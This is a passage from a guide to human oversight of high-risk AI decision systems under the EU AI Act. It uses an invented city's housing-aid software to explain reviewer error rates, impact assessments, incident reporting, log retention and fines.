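Overseers who catch 60% of errors and wrongly flag 5% of correct decisions can leave more decisions wrong than they found. Suppose the invented city's caseworkers review all 200 daily decisions, six of which are wrong, and change every one they consider wrong. They correct 3.6 of the six errors, but they also wrongly change 5% of the 194 correct decisions, which is 9.7 a day. Together with the 2.4 errors they missed, about 12 decisions a day are now wrong, twice as many as before the review.

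The reason is that correct decisions are so much more common than wrong ones. Review reduces the number of errors only if

*false-alarm rate < catch rate × (wrong decisions ÷ correct decisions)*

For the city, the limit is 60% × 6 ÷ 194, or about 1.9%. In the test, caseworkers overturned 10 of 200 correct refusals, or 5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 2.7% to 9.0%. If they treat grants the same way, the city can be fairly confident that reviewing everything would make its decisions worse.

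The limit becomes stricter as the system improves. If an update reduced the daily errors from six to two and the caseworkers still caught 60% of them, their false-alarm rate would have to stay below 0.6%. A city that buys a more accurate system should therefore test its oversight again, because review may now do more harm than good.

The calculation also shows why the override rate cannot measure the quality of oversight. Suppose three teams each review the same 200 decisions and change 12 of them:

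| Errors corrected | Correct decisions wrongly changed | Wrong decisions afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 9 | 12 |
| 0 | 12 | 18 |

All three teams override 6% of decisions, but one leaves the number of errors unchanged and another triples it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends comparing the override rate with the system's measured error rate, but even when the two rates match, a team may be overriding correct decisions instead of incorrect ones.

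### Counting harm as well as errors

The calculation so far counts every error equally, although wrong refusals usually do more harm than wrong grants. The EDPS recommends telling operators which kind of error deserves more attention. The city can reflect this in a test by giving each kind of error a weight.

Suppose the city decides that a wrong refusal is five times as bad as a wrong grant. With the same catch rate and false-alarm rate for both kinds of decision, a day's review has these effects:

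| Decisions reviewed | Errors before | Errors after | Weighted harm before | Weighted harm after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 refusals | 4 | 3.9 | 20 | 10.3 |
| 150 grants | 2 | 8.2 | 2 | 37.8 |
| All 200 | 6 | 12.1 | 22 | 48.1 |

Reviewing the refusals hardly changes the number of errors but halves the harm, because the caseworkers correct 2.4 wrong refusals and add 2.3 wrong grants. At this weight, the review would still be worthwhile if the caseworkers wrongly overturned up to 26% of the correct refusals. Reviewing the grants does great harm, because wrongly overturning a grant takes aid away from a household entitled to it.

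These figures strengthen the case for the mixed design, in which grants are automatic and refusals need a caseworker's approval. If a caseworker finds an error in the sample of grants, a second caseworker should confirm it before anyone withdraws aid. Reversing a refusal doesn't need a second check, because wrongly granting aid does less harm than wrongly withdrawing it.

The result depends on the weight of five, which is an assumption. Choosing the weight is a political judgement about how to balance a family's home against public money, so the head of the housing office or the city council should choose it. They should do this before the test, because someone who already knows the results could pick a weight that makes almost any review look useful.

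### What to do with a poor result

The right remedy depends on why caseworkers missed the errors or overturned correct decisions. Before choosing one, the city should look at which files they got wrong and how well they decided cases without the system's output.

**Retraining** is appropriate if caseworkers also decide the planted cases badly without the system's output, or if one person does much worse than the others over a large number of files. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must take further training and pass a test before they return to work, according to Riz à Porta and colleagues. In the invented city, a caseworker could decide simple applications by hand during retraining. The files from the failed test make good training material, since direct exposure to failures reduced automation bias in research cited by the EDPS. The city then needs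 different files for the next test.

The screen should be redesigned if caseworkers recognise errors on their own but miss them after seeing the system's refusal. The software could show the documents first and reveal the refusal only after the caseworker has recorded a view. If caseworkers overturn too many correct refusals, they may need clearer criteria for objecting. The provider has to make any changes to the screen, so the city should send it the test results, not just a general complaint.

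A public body can **restrict** the system if caseworkers catch some kinds of error but not others. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a hospital committee that limits an AI tool to certain groups of patients. Suppose the invented city's caseworkers catch 85% of wrong income figures but only 25% of mistakes about student income. The city can send all student applications to caseworkers without a decision from the system, and keep using the system for the rest while it works on a better solution.

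The city should **stop** the automatic decisions if review still fails to reduce the harm after these changes, or if the errors that get through review are too serious to wait for them. In another of Gaube and colleagues' examples, a clinical lead suspends an AI tool for the affected conditions and reports the problem to the vendor. After stopping the decisions, the city can use its continuity plan. The ICO advises agreeing in advance how long such a fallback can last while the developers repair the system. The test plan should state which result would trigger the stop, so that the city's managers don't have to decide this when they can least do without the system.

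The city should repeat the test after any of these measures, with the same target. If it lowers the target from 50% to 40% because the caseworkers caught only 45%, it will pass the next test without protecting any more households.

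## Running the oversight and keeping the proof

A good test result shows that caseworkers could find errors on the day of the test, with the version of the software they tested. A public body must also keep its oversight working for years and be able to prove that it did. Several other duties in Article 26 are relevant to this and begin before the first decision. Most of them require the body to inform the right people in time.

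### Before the first decision

The order of the preparations matters, because some of them depend on others. The invented city could proceed as follows.

1. **Turn the instructions for use into tasks.** Article 26(1), as the European Commission reproduces it, requires "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to ensure that staff follow the instructions. The city should list every oversight measure in them, with the person who carries it out and the record it leaves. If the provider wants a caseworker to check each refusal that rests on a missing income document, somebody has to build the filter that finds those refusals. If the city can't carry out a measure with its planned staff, it should settle this with the provider before launch.
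2. **Assess the impact on fundamental rights** and send the result to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act.
3. **Register.** Under Article 49, a public authority has to register itself and its use of the system in the EU database. The entry includes a summary of the impact assessment, so the assessment has to come first. If the provider has not registered the system, Article 26(8) forbids the city to use it.
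4. **Inform the staff.** Article 26(7) requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before they use a high-risk system at the workplace.

The duty to inform staff covers workers who "will be subject to the use" of the system. That wording fits software that ranks or schedules employees better than software that decides on housing aid. But the invented system's log records how long each caseworker looks at a file and how often they override it. The city should tell caseworkers what the system records and who can see it. If the city later buys an AI tool that uses these records to evaluate caseworkers, the tool will probably be high-risk too, because Annex III covers monitoring and evaluating employees' performance.

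### What Article 27 asks about oversight

Public bodies must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. So must private organisations that provide public services, and *Recital 96* gives housing as an example. Systems used in critical infrastructure are exempt, so a city whose AI system controls traffic lights may need overseers but no assessment.

The European Commission's *Article 27* lists six elements for the deployer to describe. The first four are the processes in which it will use the system, the period and frequency of use, the groups of people affected, and the specific risks of harm to them. The fifth is "the implementation of human oversight measures, according to the instructions for use". The sixth is what the deployer will do if those risks materialise, including its internal governance and complaint mechanisms.

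The fifth element requires only a description. "Trained caseworkers monitor the system and can override any decision" would arguably be enough, and would tell the authority almost nothing. A better answer for the invented city would say that:

- caseworkers decide all 50 proposed refusals a day, at 15 minutes each
- three reviewers are on duty, and none of them takes more than 24 files
- they also check a random 15 of the 150 automatic grants
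- any one overseer can stop the system
- in the last test, reviewers caught 30 of 50 planted errors.

Few offices will want to send that last figure to an authority, but it connects the oversight to the risks. At that catch rate, an average of 1.6 households a day are still wrongly refused. In the sixth element, the city then has to explain how those households can complain and how quickly it will respond.

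Article 27(2) lets a deployer rely on earlier assessments in similar cases, or on an existing assessment by the provider. This can save work on the system's known weaknesses, but the provider does not know how many caseworkers the city employs or how much time they have. The city also has to update the assessment when one of its elements changes, for example when the number of reviewers drops from three to two.

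The Digital Omnibus made it easier for deployers to base parts of their Article 27 fundamental rights impact assessment on the data protection impact assessment that the GDPR requires for risky uses of personal data. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new texts, shows that a deployer may now refer to the relevant sections of the data protection assessment or copy them. For oversight, this only works if those sections cover what Article 27 requires. A data protection assessment may describe how a household can demand human intervention, while Article 27 requires the deployer to describe how overseers work when nobody has complained.

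### The Commission's draft template

The Commission's AI Office has to provide a questionnaire for the assessment. A draft, which the Office wrote with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, came out on 16 November 2026 (European Commission, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). The questions follow the structure of Article 27(1), where the fifth element covers oversight measures and the sixth covers complaints. An explanatory notice covers who has to do an assessment, when, and how the duty relates to the provider's obligations.

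Anyone can comment on the draft template until 15 January 2027. The AI Office also invited deployers to volunteer by 4 December 2026 to try it on one of their own systems. Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it and submit the completed form to the market surveillance authority. The Commission plans an online version as well.

Article 27 does not require deployers to report how many errors their overseers catch. A public body that thinks the questionnaire should cover this can say so in the consultation. It can also start its own assessment now, before the duty applies in December 2027, because the six elements are already law. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, by the civil society organisation ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, is meant mainly for public authorities and divides the work into five phases.

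### Monitoring, suspending and reporting

Once the system is running, Article 26(5) requires the deployer to monitor it on the basis of the instructions for use. What the deployer has to do about a problem depends on how serious it is. These are invented cases from the housing office:

| What happens | What the city has to do |
|---|---|
| A caseworker corrects one mistyped income | Correct the decision and log it |
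| Reviewers override more refusals of students than in earlier months | Pass the figures to the provider where relevant, for the provider's own monitoring |
| An update counts one-off income as salary in dozens of cases, although staff follow the instructions | Inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use |
| A man wrongly refused emergency aid sleeps outside and suffers severe frostbite | Immediately inform the provider, then any importer or distributor and the authority |

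The duty to suspend depends on a "risk within the meaning of Article 79(1)", a concept from product safety law that means harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable given the system's purpose. A few errors a day that the provider has disclosed and reviewers mostly correct would probably not reach this level. The Act sets no numerical threshold, so the city should set its own before launch. For example, it could call in the head of the office whenever refusals exceed 70 a day without explanation or the same error appears in ten files.

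Article 26(5) requires the deployer to suspend use of "that AI system", not only of the faulty function. If the fault affects only refusals, the city could argue that holding back refusals is enough, but stopping all new decisions and agreeing a partial restart with the authority would be safer. Existing aid should continue, as in any safe stop.

**Serious incidents.** The Act defines a serious incident as a malfunction or other incident that directly or indirectly leads to certain harms, including death, serious harm to health, and infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The inclusion of indirect harm matters for a benefits office because a refusal letter injures nobody by itself. An ordinary miscalculation under national housing law may not infringe any EU obligation, but a fault that led to refusals mainly for citizens of other member states could well do so.

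Under Article 73, the provider must report a serious incident to the authority within 15 days, or 10 if someone has died. The period can start when the deployer learns of the incident. If a caseworker in the invented city hears about the frostbite on 1 March and the city informs the provider on 12 March, the provider has four days left. If the city cannot reach the provider, Article 73 applies to the city, with the necessary adjustments.

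The provider must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. Anyone following the earlier advice to return to the previous version after a faulty update should therefore first save a copy of the faulty version and its logs.

MLex's *AI users, developers see draft EU guidance, template for serious incident reporting* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the Commission published draft guidance and a form for reporting serious incidents. Whatever form the city uses, the city should name one person, with a deputy for weekends, to decide whether to report an incident. That person should also record each decision not to report, with the reasons, because otherwise nobody can later tell whether an incident went unreported after considered judgement or because oversight failed.

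**Unequal treatment.** The city should monitor whether the system or its reviewers make more mistakes about some groups than others. This may require sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or disability, which data protection law normally restricts. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extends to deployers a legal basis for using such data to detect and correct bias, but only in exceptional cases and where strictly necessary. Its recitals recognise that harmful bias can also result from what deployers do, but they do not mention reviewers who override selectively. The city should take legal advice before relying on this basis to examine its own caseworkers.

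### Telling households and explaining decisions

Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people that a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them, but it does not specify when to tell them. The invented city should do so on the application form, while the applicant can still mention facts that the system might miss, and again in the decision letter. The letter should also say how to reach a person who can change the decision. Because the system evaluates the income of everyone in the household, the city should address the notice to every adult member.

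Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation after a deployer makes a decision about them based on a high-risk system's output. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

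The right in Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. The GDPR gives people access to meaningful information about the logic involved in solely automated decisions. Article 86 therefore probably adds most where a caseworker approves what the system proposes, as with the invented city's refusals.

An explanation of the system's role also has to describe the human's role truthfully. If every refusal letter includes the sentence "A caseworker has checked your application", that sentence will be false for any application logged as "not reviewed". The software should take this information from the log instead of using standard text.

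Requests for explanations can also improve oversight, because a caseworker must reread the file to explain a refusal. A caseworker who cannot explain it has good reason to reopen the case. The city should count how often a request leads to a correction.

A city cannot pass on reasons that its provider does not have. As with AI agents, this is a particular risk when the provider builds on another company's model. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026), based on work with a bank on hiring software of this kind, warns that the missing information ultimately harms the people affected. The city should ask for sample explanations before it buys.

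### How long to keep the logs

Under Article 26(6), deployers must keep the logs that the system generates automatically, as far as they control them. They must keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless EU or national law provides otherwise.

Six months is too short a time to keep logs of housing aid decisions. The invented city usually grants aid for twelve months, so it may discover a wrong grant only when the household applies for renewal. If the city deleted the log after six months, nobody could find out why the system granted the aid or which other households the same fault affected. Keeping logs for eighteen months would cover the year of aid and another six months for corrections and appeals. Data protection law also limits how much the city may keep, so it could store the decision, the reasons and the software version for the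 full period but delete copies of documents that are already in the case file.

If the system runs on the provider's servers, the city may not control the logs and so may have no duty to keep them. The contract should still give the city its own copy, because it will need the evidence in a dispute with the provider.

### What a log can and cannot prove

A city can keep every log entry for years and still be unable to show that anyone could have prevented a wrong decision. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026), a technical report on AI agents, explains that a record can support a yes-or-no finding about a particular event, such as whether a human was able to intervene, only if the answer follows from what the record contains.

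In the version of the invented system that holds each refusal for two hours, the log for a Tuesday shows a refusal at 9 a.m., no intervention, and a letter sent at 11 a.m. The log would be identical whether the three reviewers were at their desks with time to read the file or at a training session until noon, so nobody can tell from it whether a person could have stepped in.

Janssen concludes that the record needs two additional kinds of information:

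- A **typing** assigns each event to the category that matters in law. Without it, the log may show that "user 17" was online but not that user 17 was an appointed overseer.
- A **relation** connects the events on which the answer depends. Without it, the log may list overseers and refusals but not whether a particular overseer could have changed a particular refusal in time.

To show whether a human could intervene, the record has to include who had the authority at that moment and how long they had to use it. Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, but it does not expressly require this information. A record may therefore satisfy the logging duty and still not show that effective oversight was possible. Making the log tamper-proof does not fix this, because it only proves that nobody changed the entries.

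The same problem arises when an AI agent recalculates an amount that a caseworker has already approved. If the log records the approval and the payment change as separate entries without linking them, a reader cannot tell whether the approval covered the new amount.

Janssen's argument is close to pure logic, since nobody can learn from a record what it does not contain. Janssen accepts that the criterion would be trivial if the logs in use already had this information. To test this, Janssen plans to give the same cases to three groups of experts. The first would get a plain log, the second a log that also links related events, and the third a log with both links and legal categories. If the first group did as well as the third, the criterion would be wrong or trivial. The report contains no results yet.

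The claim also covers only the minimum a record needs. A record with all the right fields can still be incomplete, wrongly labelled or dishonest. The criterion applies only to findings about particular events, not to statistical properties such as fairness. The share of errors that reviewers catch is also statistical, so the city needs its planted-error tests however good its logs are.

For each refusal, the invented city should be able to show who was responsible for the file, whether they were on duty, how many other files they had, and whether the override function was working. Much of this is in the staff rotas and mandates, which the AI system does not generate, so the six-month minimum in Article 26(6) does not cover them. An office that deletes its rotas after three months could comply with that article and still lose its best evidence.

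### A model oversight file

The Act does not require a single file on oversight. But an authority can ask for evidence, and Article 26(12) obliges deployers to cooperate. The invented city could keep the following:

| Item | What it proves | Who keeps it | When it is renewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for use, with the task list | Each oversight measure has a person responsible for it | Head of the housing office | With every update |
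| Impact assessment and proof of submission | The city considered the risks before launch | Legal department | When any of the six elements changes |
| Appointments | Who was an overseer on a given date | Personnel department | Every year and with each staff change |
| Mandates | Overseers had the power to change and stop decisions | Head of the housing office | Every year and when the work changes |
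| Training results | Each overseer could do the task when assessed | Personnel department | After changes to the model, the data, the rules or a function, and every year |
| Rota and number of files per person | Someone with enough time was on duty | Shift lead | Every day |
| Test results | How many errors reviewers catch and how many they add | Internal audit | Every three months and after model updates |
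| Override records | Reviewers use their powers, and corrections reach the payment system | Technical monitor | Continuously, with a monthly check |
| System log | What the system decided, when and in which version | Technical monitor | Continuously; each entry stays for 18 months |
| Stop drills | One person can stop the system, and existing aid continues | Shift lead | Twice a year, once outside office hours |
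| Incident register | The city reacted in time, or had reasons not to report | Head of the housing office | With each incident |
| Notices and explanations | Households knew about the system and received reasons | Housing office | When a form or letter changes |

Internal audit should keep the test results because the housing office has an interest in good ones. Training and test records contain information about individual caseworkers, so the version for outsiders should show only team results unless an authority needs more.

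In September 2028, the authority asks the invented city about a refusal from 14 March. The log shows that a reviewer opened the payslip and confirmed the refusal after 12 minutes. According to the rota, it was the reviewer's 19th file that day, within the limit of 24. The mandate was in force, and the reviewer had passed the training in January. The city can therefore prove that a competent person with enough time and authority examined the case, but not that the refusal was right. The team's catch rate of 60% in the city's most recent test suggests that such a reviewer misses two wrong refusals in five.

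If the rota had shown that this was the reviewer's 41st file, the same records would count against the city. The city still has reason to keep them, because it can use them to discover the overload first. Every three months, internal audit could pick ten decisions at random and try to establish from each file whether a person could have intervened in time. If the auditors can't tell in three of the ten cases, the city knows which records to improve.

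### Supervision and fines

National market surveillance authorities supervise deployers under the AI Act. For most uses in law enforcement, migration and justice, member states must give this role to the data protection authority or to a body with similar independence. The data protection authority remains responsible for the GDPR, so the invented city might have to answer to two authorities about the same refusal.

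A deployer that breaches Article 26 can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information is €7.5 million or 1%. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11 understanding fines under the AI Act* describes the higher fine as covering the obligations in Chapters III and IV of the Act. The list in Article 99(4), as adopted in 2024, is narrower. It includes Article 26 but not Article 27, so the penalty for a missing impact assessment depends on national law.

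The percentages apply only to undertakings, which broadly means businesses, so a city department that can be fined faces at most the fixed amounts. Under Article 99(8), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 99*, each member state decides to what extent authorities can fine public bodies. One country could fine the invented city like a company, while another could exempt it. A city exempt from fines still has the same duties. The authority can still order it to correct the problem, and a household can still challenge the city's refusal in court.

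Article 99(7) lists the factors authorities must consider when setting a fine. Three of them depend heavily on records: whether the deployer itself reported the infringement, whether it acted intentionally or negligently, and what it did to reduce the harm. A city that finds 40 unreviewed refusals, reports them and reopens the cases within a week is in a much better position than one whose reviewers had complained about the backlog for months. Inventing the missing reviews afterwards risks a second fine for misleading the authority.

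### EU institutions

SpringLex's *Article 99 Penalties* quotes a definition that makes the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) the market surveillance authority for AI systems used by the EU's own institutions, bodies and agencies. The EDPS also supervises how they handle personal data, under a regulation that largely mirrors the GDPR and has its own rule on automated decisions. An EU agency therefore has the same supervisor for AI and data protection, while a city may have two.

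Article 100 sets lower fines for EU institutions. According to the law firm CMS, the maximum is €1.5 million for prohibited AI practices and €750,000 for other breaches. An EU agency that appointed no overseers would risk at most a twentieth of the €15 million that Article 99 allows. Member states can exempt their national authorities from fines, but they cannot exempt an EU agency.

The EDPS's 2025 paper on human oversight, the source of the Polish and Robodebt cases described earlier, matters especially to these institutions because the EDPS supervises them. Following the paper does not prove compliance with Article 26, but an agency that ignores its main recommendations, such as protecting operators from reprisals when they override a system, should expect the EDPS to ask why. Each agency would do well to add a page to its oversight file that lists every recommendation with either what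 the agency has done about it or why it has not adopted it.
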